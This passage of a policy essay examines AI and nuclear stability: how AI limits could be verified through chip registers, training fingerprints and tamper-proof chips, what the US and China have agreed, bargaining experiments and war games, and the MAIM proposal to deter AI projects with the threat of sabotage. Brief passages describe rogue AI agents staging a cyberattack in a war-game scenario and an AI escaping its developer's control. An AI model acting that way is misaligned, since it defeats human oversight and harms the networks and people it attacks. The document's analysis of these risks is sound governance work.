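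The proposal's best feature is that a cartel needs far fewer members than a universal treaty, and only a few companies build the most advanced models and chips. Its weakness is that inspectors can't learn anything about unlabeled systems from the labels on declared military ones. A state that wanted to surprise its rival would do the work on hardware registered as civilian, and inspectors would be back in the dead zone. The standards could still prevent some accidents and misunderstandings, such as a rival mistaking a weather model for a targeting system, but they would be much less useful against a government that meant to deceive.

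The other common objection to AI treaties is that a model can become obsolete while diplomats are still arguing about definitions. Perry World House argues that this concern is overstated, because nuclear risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which takes years. This argument is persuasive for systems that change training, doctrine and command, but less so for software that can be fielded quickly, such as a program that finds launchers in existing images.

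### From counting chips to checking what they do

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with hardware, because chips are physical objects and only a few factories can make the best ones. A rule might cap the total number of calculations used to train a model at, say, 10²⁷. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training uses perhaps 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about 290 days, while a secret cluster of 10,000 would need almost eight years.

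Inspectors would therefore not have to find every chip, at least at first. But the cap has the same weakness as SALT I's limit on launchers. Better training methods get more capability from each calculation, just as MIRVs put more warheads on each launcher. If such methods halve the required computation every eight months, then after two years a model as good as today's largest legal one would take an eighth as much, and the secret cluster could train it in about a year. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of how AI chips could support international agreements, accepts that any threshold will be imperfect and says that governments would have to keep monitoring and renegotiating it. Treaty members may find that hard, given that the chemical weapons lists changed once in two decades.

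The next step is to know where the chips are. Satellite estimates such as Cottier and Bye's for the Horinger site are far too rough to enforce a cap on chips. A treaty would need an international register, and none exists for AI chips. Aarne and Petrie propose one that covers chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres. Governments would also have to account for the many powerful chips already in use. This step has the closest precedent, since nuclear inspectors have kept accounts of uranium and plutonium for decades.

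*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are computing, which their location alone doesn't reveal. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and re-run small parts of the training to see whether the record would have produced them. If 1 per cent of the chips hold traces of secret work, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, however large the data centre is.

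*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested parts of this on small language models and showed that a verifier can catch several ways of lying about the data behind a model. Nobody has done it for a leading model in a rival's data centre. The re-run would then have to take place on computers both governments trusted, using data that the developer regards as one of its most valuable secrets.

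Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the device if it detects tampering. The processor could certify, for example, that the chip had taken part in no training run above the cap. It could also enforce the cap by halting the computation. In principle this is the best answer yet to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a rival would learn only that the chip had complied, the same idea behind the detector for Soviet missiles.

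Everything then depends on whether rivals trust the device. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a government with that history in mind would look for hidden flaws in any American design. They suggest several remedies:

- Both blocs could design the device together and justify every choice to each other.
- Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip locking if the two disagree.
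- Each could build the sealed enclosure for the chips the other uses, since it would have every reason to make that enclosure hard to open.

They would not apply the last arrangement to the processor itself. A flaw in the part that licenses a chip to run could let one bloc switch off the other's computers, which is a serious worry for any government considering such chips for its armed forces. Requiring two processors to agree would not fully remove this risk, since either bloc might then be able to stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

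Production would also need monitoring. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, representatives of each bloc would watch the factories alongside cameras, independent laboratories would test the processors, and buyers would receive devices at random so that a cheat could not collect a doctored batch. Inspectors would also take apart one finished device in a thousand, which would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored devices about 63 per cent of the time and a batch of 3,000 about 95 per cent of the time, but a batch of 100 less than 10 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore guards fairly well against a large secret training programme, which needs many chips, but poorly against someone who only wants to copy a finished model out of the system, because one compromised device may be enough to do that.

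| Step | Demonstrated | Only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting computing power | Rough estimates of large sites from satellite images | A complete international register of AI chips |
| Checking a training run | Tests on small language models | Checks on a leading model in a rival's data centre |
| Limits built into chips | Commercial security chips and tamper-resistant cases | A guarantee processor and enclosure that rivals trust |
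| Overseeing production | Factory testing by chip makers | Joint oversight by rival governments |

Aarne and Petrie believe that governments could expand a basic version fairly quickly and reach very high confidence with enough time, but this is their judgement about technology that nobody has built for the purpose. Even a working system would only detect violations, and deterring them would also take a credible response, such as sanctions or the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

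The methods are also aimed at large training runs, because these need the most hardware. The software surprises that most worry a nuclear state might need much less hardware. A state could openly train a model within every limit, then run it on a modest number of chips to search sonar recordings. Inspectors could rule that out only if they knew what the model was for.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

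The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements side by side, and the two are almost identical. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council wrote "AI". *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI", although the White House had said that both sides agreed to the new name.

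Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Washington and Moscow were more specific in 1971, eight years after they set up their hotline. They promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel would be more useful with a similar list. An obvious entry would be an AI system that had escaped its developer's control and was attacking the other country's networks, since the victim might otherwise mistake this for a deliberate attack.

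A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That refusal may be why the September summit also dealt directly with the armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but the ministry gave few details.

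Describing US aims for the dialogue with China, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human judgement (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods could matter later, because governments will need common measurements before they can agree on common limits. But the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

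Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin. Their declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) has four short points. The last repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the presidents set no date for the dialogue and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. China has long refused formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, so even an undated promise is some movement.

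The day after the summit, Bessent announced a separate understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI, but his account left its scope uncertain. In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another spoke only of major military operations. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It seems to extend a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was also a statement of principle, and Perry World House observes that governments have found it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have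 not formally renounced them.

The September and November agreements do not limit how capable an AI model may be, how much computing power goes into it or how fast companies automate their research. Both states remain free to use AI to track submarines, find mobile launchers, improve missile defences or prepare cyberattacks. A rule on human control would not prevent a disarming strike either, because an AI could find every enemy weapon and plan the attack, and a president's approval would satisfy the rule.

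The rule could still reduce the danger of a war started by machine error, provided that the humans involved are willing to question the machine. It would be very difficult to verify, because a warning system that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. The only difference might be a software setting. To prove compliance, a state would have to open its nuclear command system to its rival, which could then learn how to disable it.

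## Experiments and war games on sudden power shifts

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons matters most when a government thinks it is about to lose its deterrent. No major nuclear power has been in that position, so researchers have studied rough versions of it with other people. They have paid students to bargain while one side grows weaker, asked members of parliament how they would respond to nuclear threats, and had AI specialists and policymakers play out a race for AGI.

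### Students who know they will grow weaker

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model of a declining state into a game for 72 students. In each round, two anonymous players divided a $1 prize. Player A proposed a split, and player B accepted or rejected it. Rejection represented war, which cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner of a computer lottery the whole prize in that round and all later ones. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but 30 per cent from the second round on, and both players knew this from the start.

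The two groups of 36 differed only in the probability that the game continued after each round, which was 0.3 for one group and 0.7 for the other. At 0.3, there will probably be no second round, so B's coming weakness hardly matters, and the model predicts that B will accept any offer of at least 73 cents. At 0.7, fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to B on average, while waiting is worth at most $1.56 even if A gives up the whole first prize, so B should reject every offer.

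Each student played 11 opponents, then played them all again. The table shows how often B chose to fight in the first round.

| Games counted | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| First series, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| Second series, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| Second series, offers of 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

With practice, the students moved in the direction the model predicts, but not nearly as far. The 12-point gap across all offers in the second series could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but the 26-point gap for generous offers is much less likely to be. About half of the pairs in the short games fought although a settlement was available, partly because A offered too little. The average offer was 63 cents, ten cents less than B needed according to the model. In the long games, more than a third of the B players accepted a deal that they should have refused under the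 model.

Tingley also ran the long version with a class on game theory. Students who had heard the lecture on repeated games fought about 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, although the margin of error ran from 5 points less to 25 points more. If the effect is real, understanding the situation better makes people more likely to attack, so experienced officials may not be more peaceful than students.

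In prisoner's dilemma experiments, by contrast, people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Neither player in those games is about to lose the power to punish the other for cheating.

Both of Tingley's groups faced the same shift in power, so his experiment does not show how much fighting the shift itself caused. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested this more directly and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, whether a player had private information made no significant difference. This fits Fearon's argument that better intelligence would not prevent such wars, though secret weapons programmes are a separate problem. A case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War supported the laboratory results.

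In the model, only the ratio of war's cost to the stakes matters, so the small stakes in the laboratory do not invalidate the experiment. But that ratio was far lower than it would be in a nuclear war. In the long games, war cost each player only 6 per cent of the prize's expected value over the whole game. If it had cost B more than about $2.11, the model would have predicted peace. The results support the basic mechanism when war costs little relative to the stakes, but leave open whether fear of nuclear retaliation would override it.

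Tingley did not vary the speed of the shift either. Spreading the same drop over several rounds would directly test whether speed itself is dangerous, as the bargaining models predict.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

A state that fears defeat can also try to make its threats harder to ignore. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether handing the nuclear launch decision to a computer would do this. Drawing on Schelling's game of chicken, they reasoned that a leader may back down at the last moment because nuclear war would be suicidal, but a computer will follow its program.

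Their British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that President Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, humans kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Both versions added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

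In September 2023, 800 members of the public took the first survey. Those who read about the automated system rated a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points more likely, on average, than those who read about human control. Twenty per cent of the automation group strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 per cent of the human-control group. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

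Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 members of parliament, who read versions with and without automation in random order. The MPs rated the chance of a nuclear launch almost the same in both, at 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without. Yet automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Russia.

As the theory predicted, the MPs became more willing to back down, but contrary to the theory, they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Explicit threats of either kind were also more effective than the vague warning. In the first survey, they raised the share who thought a launch more likely than not from 35 to 56 per cent and lowered support for defying Russia from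 54 to 45 per cent.

The surveys gave automation an advantage it might not really have, because respondents were told to assume the system existed. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 summary, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state could hardly prove its claim to have such a system by publishing the code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state also has reason to bluff if automation frightens rivals. But Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make rivals hesitate.

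They strongly advise against building one. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, hackers could trigger or disable the system, and a system based on machine learning might make decisions that nobody fully understands. The threat can also backfire politically. Explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for higher military spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. These effects may take years to harm the state making the threat, whereas its rival might back down within days.

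### When the order to retaliate might not get through

The surveys concerned a threat made to protect a conquest. A state may have a more defensive reason to automate if it fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. After such an attack, its missiles might survive but never be used.

Suppose a state's missiles have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, but the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of cutting off the leadership before it can order retaliation. The chance of retaliation is then only 36 per cent. An automatic backup that works nine times in ten would raise it to about 85 per cent. If the attacker had only a 5 per cent chance of cutting off the leadership, the same backup would raise the chance of retaliation from about 86 to 90 per cent. The backup would carry the same risk of an accidental launch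 in both cases, though it would add very little to the chance of retaliation in the second.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces to make automated launch less tempting. They also propose a treaty against it. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, though they think a public commitment would mean more serious consequences for cheating.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviet Perimeter system looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion before it would pass on launch authority. A radar error alone would not have set it off, though such an error could trigger a launch under a launch-on-warning policy. A state that expects AI to speed up conventional war may be tempted to use an earlier trigger, which would remove much of this protection against false alarms.

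A war game that Schwartz and Horowitz cite suggests that fear for the nuclear command system is reasonable. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave some groups of military officers, officials and academics a cyber exploit against their opponent's nuclear command system. Many players used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with the exploit launched a nuclear attack. The players knew their advantage might not last, and a sudden AI breakthrough would offer a similar advantage.

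### Playing out an AI race

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Players included employees of AI companies, think-tank staff, insurers and students. In at least ten sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance.

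On each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort without knowing the other teams' choices. A team could keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. The crisis came when one or more teams approached the most advanced level of AI in the game, and a dice roll helped determine whether their system was safe.

In the races, teams often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Governments sometimes tried to negotiate near the end but usually failed under time pressure. When they did reach a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the closing minutes. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced level on the final turn, so the race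 did not always produce a single winner.

Players got the best results when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification. The facilitators came to think that success also depended on a guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy. In the bargaining models, a rising state finds this promise the hardest to make credible.

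Some of these patterns came from the rules and the people involved. The designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, which helps explain why regulation usually lagged. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and later drew the lessons, and they had filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worried about AI risk, and five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where that concern is common.

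The scheduled ending may also have encouraged betrayal, because a team that broke an agreement in the last few minutes would face no consequences in a later turn. Tingley avoided this problem by ending each game at random. Like Tingley's players, real governments don't know which turn will be the last, unless they believe that AGI will settle the contest for good.

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises open with a technological surprise, and players acting as the president's senior national security advisers recommend a response. Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved, reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out to about 13 players per session.

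In the six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, Predd and colleagues told players that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked for government support. Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and they saw opportunities to give those companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

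Participants disagreed about what their responses should achieve. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those with the opposite priority would trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, leaving less time to discover any errors in the original intelligence.

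*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about AI and biological threats. The proposed capabilities included monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, better biological surveillance, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Much of this would help a government notice a crisis sooner, which would also be useful against a surprise from a rival state.

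### How players' choices compare with the models

The results are most clearly alike for the side that is falling behind, which fought more often in Tingley's long games and often attacked in Intelligence Rising before its rival could use the new technology. Intelligence Rising also fits the finding of Abraham and colleagues that cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. These similarities are stronger evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. Tingley's students had no reason to think about AI, while the Intelligence Rising players focused almost entirely on it but were free to negotiate, spy and cheat.

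The models do worse at predicting how many people will fight. They predict a sharp dividing line between peace and war, but in the laboratory many pairs fought where the models predicted peace, and many settled where they predicted war. A government should therefore not feel secure just because a calculation shows that a bargain exists, or treat war as inevitable because it shows that none does.

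None of these methods gives the probability of a real war. The 63 per cent in Tingley's second series depends on his payoffs, and an exact count of attacks in Intelligence Rising would depend on its rules and facilitators. An MP answering a survey doesn't have to deal with allies or live with the decision. War games are better at revealing moves that a model or questionnaire leaves out, such as signing a treaty while secretly continuing the research it bans.

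Unlike RAND's exercises, Tingley's game told players exactly how much weaker B would become and when. The players in Two Moonshots had to act on disputed claims about a technology they defined differently, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. The simple bargaining model represents the size of that advantage as *D* and assumes both states already know it.

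## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Some players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted to hinder China's progress towards AGI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on the same idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which any state that seeks dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

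### The argument for MAIM

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sole control of superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disrupt it, and would rather do so than wait.
4. The leading state knows this, and would rather hold back than fight.

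If all this is true, the threat of sabotage deters bids for dominance. Because of the commitment problem, good intentions would not remove the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted that states will behave this way and also recommended that they do so in an orderly fashion. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney separates the two claims and estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will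 back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and a commenter on his essay who was more confident of low-level Chinese sabotage got about 60 per cent.

The recommended threats form an escalation ladder that rises from covert interference, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to stop. The main red line is intelligence recursion, for example by a fleet of thousands of AI systems. Governments would discuss other red lines as the technology changed. They would also introduce inspections and checks on the location of chips, so they would not have to rely on spies alone.

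MAIM also requires projects to stay vulnerable. States would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. Delaney infers that a government that favours MAIM should not give its AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity. This is awkward because anyone who can break in to damage a model may also be able to steal it. *Superintelligence Strategy* elsewhere recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and a government can't easily leave its projects open to Chinese sabotage without also exposing them to these groups.

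### Acting first instead of retaliating

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, a state that leaves its rivals alone has little to fear from their weapons. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage a rival's AI project before anyone has attacked them, even if the rival calls the project peaceful. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

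*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula that helps to explain the difference. Suppose a disarming nuclear strike costs *I* to carry out and succeeds with probability *π*. Success is worth *V* to the attacker, and failure brings retaliation that costs it *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a strike that works nine times in ten is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If it works only one time in ten, the prize has to exceed 910. A secure second strike therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. In the same work's model of the AGI race, waiting is unsafe because the loser ends up with almost nothing and, if the winner can't control its AI, shares in the disaster. This result assumes the winner dominates completely, which Fearon disputes.

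Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by preemption, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, because it only has to hold off a destabilizing race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. This is a fair answer to critics who merely list the ways MAIM differs from MAD. But nuclear deterrence was tolerable in a crisis because a frightened government did not have to act at once, and their answer gives up that feature.

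Deterrence could protect AI projects instead of threatening them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This would be closer to MAD than MAIM is, and would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

### Can rivals see a project coming?

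In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough for this kind of deterrence to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are easiest to observe, but they may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government could miss an advance like this. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

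Arnold adds that AI research is spread over many laboratories and sites. He also argues that spying on them may make the race worse, because an agent who can report on a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage has another reason to mislead rivals about its progress, since it is safer if they think it is behind.

Research from 2026 gives a better idea of how much computing power a state could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has identified the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public information, so an intelligence service could presumably do better. It also traced 15.7 million of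 the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Half a million would be enough for fifty sites of 10,000 chips each.

One huge secret data centre would be harder to hide than fifty small ones. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which might show up in a study of the power grid, although a reactor like those on aircraft carriers could supply that much off the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea site of this size is technically feasible, but that satellites would probably detect its construction or maintenance if someone were watching the shipyards and cable-laying ships. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building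 would be easier. A state could also spread its training over many small sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a very dispersed network would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race for superintelligence. They argue that states that cannot see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to attack early with or without MAIM, and that more communication and inspection should reduce the temptation. They are right about the source of the danger, but their reply does not show that MAIM could deter a project nobody has noticed, and it relies on inspections that no rival has yet accepted. For now, a state can probably find the largest sites, but it cannot tell from outside what their chips are computing.

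### Where to draw the line

Even a government that could see all of its rivals' AI work would have to decide when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a red line must be clear to communicate, possible for rivals to monitor, and impossible for a state to avoid crossing if it does what the line forbids. He thinks a ban on recursion falls short because it comes so late. Once AI systems can do all the research, superintelligence might follow in days or weeks.

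Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Something like this is already happening without any intent to evade a red line. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but there was no day when a rival could have said that the company had begun a recursion. A laboratory that kept twenty people to approve its AI's experiments could also truthfully deny crossing the line into "fully automated" research, though it might work almost as fast.

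Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which they consider plenty of time to respond. Whether it is enough depends on how fast governments move. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it, and two to escalate to an effective response. The rival would have six months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would be two months late if the recursion took four months.

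They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. This is a good argument for some vagueness, but it applies less well to AI research. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so only the response would be uncertain. A rival may not know whether recursion has begun. The developer may not know either, and could cross the line by accident.

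The plan is also circular, as Abecassis points out. The threat of sabotage is meant to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think the process can begin with each side's own spying and sabotage and develop into shared verification. This is plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's silos before they agreed to limit them. But the silos stayed in place during the negotiations, and AI models may change before states can reach an agreement.

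Abecassis would rather set the red lines much earlier, such as at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have longer to respond. But such limits would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier red lines if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they first appear to.

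### Could sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND in 2025, most directly challenged MAIM's credibility. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence about the other's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

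Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much easier to disrupt than this suggests. The data centres are so large and produce so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A threatened state could try to fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its research, which is partly what the threat is meant to achieve.

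These points show that sabotage could delay a project, but much less clearly that it could stop one. Abecassis notes that developers can restart from an earlier saved version of a model. In the table-top exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued at a slower pace. He had never seen sabotage halt AI development altogether, though he admits his sample is small.

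A delay might still be useful if the two sides used it to negotiate. But if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race and would probably escalate. Delaney therefore expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would also accept limits on its own. MAIM depends on both that restraint and the threat of sabotage.

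A rival's willingness to attack is even more doubtful than its ability to do so. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A conventional missile strike would be riskier still, because the United States might not be able to tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying nuclear warheads. States that have bombed a rival's nuclear facilities have nearly always chosen a rival without nuclear weapons.

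Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share much of this doubt. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If so, the threat to attack is hardest to believe early on, while there is still time to negotiate, and becomes believable when little of that time is left.

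Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities. They argue that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments that understand superintelligence will come to see an attempt to build it alone as a grave provocation. They add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This makes threats of covert interference believable today, but for physical attacks on data centres in a nuclear-armed country, Hendrycks and Khoja show only that attitudes might change in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

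### Why give up a project that might survive?

A state loses its project whether it halts work to avoid sabotage or continues and a rival sabotages it. Rehman and his colleagues therefore doubted that even a credible threat would deter anyone.

A simple example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a state gains 100 if it builds superintelligence, gets 0 if it holds back, and loses the 5 it has invested if its project is sabotaged. The state does better to try unless sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time, and nobody has shown that sabotage could be that reliable. If the state is also threatened with wider punishment that would add a loss of 100, the required success rate falls to about 49 per cent. But such punishment means attacking targets other than AI, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous than disrupting the project.

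In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state from seeking superintelligence. Threats aimed at recursion in particular should push the state towards less risky methods. If it ignores repeated warnings and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will at least learn its intentions. Suppose the state in the example can also develop AI more slowly and openly, which its rivals will tolerate and which is worth 60 to it. It will then abandon the dash for dominance if sabotage works more than 38 per cent of the time.

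This is their best reply, because it explains how an imperfect threat could still change behaviour. The reply also depends on what happens to a state that holds back. If the state expects its rival to keep racing and dominate it, so that holding back is worth −100, it will try for superintelligence even if sabotage is certain to work. The threat succeeds when both sides hold back and doing so leaves each with something it values.

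### Who did it, and who might hit back?

The victim of a nuclear missile strike usually knows who fired it, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that an AI-assisted attack could imitate another country's methods. They also point out that neither side can be sure its ability to retaliate would survive. Both are serious gaps in MAIM by the standards of MAD.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who was responsible. This is correct as an account of the basic threat.

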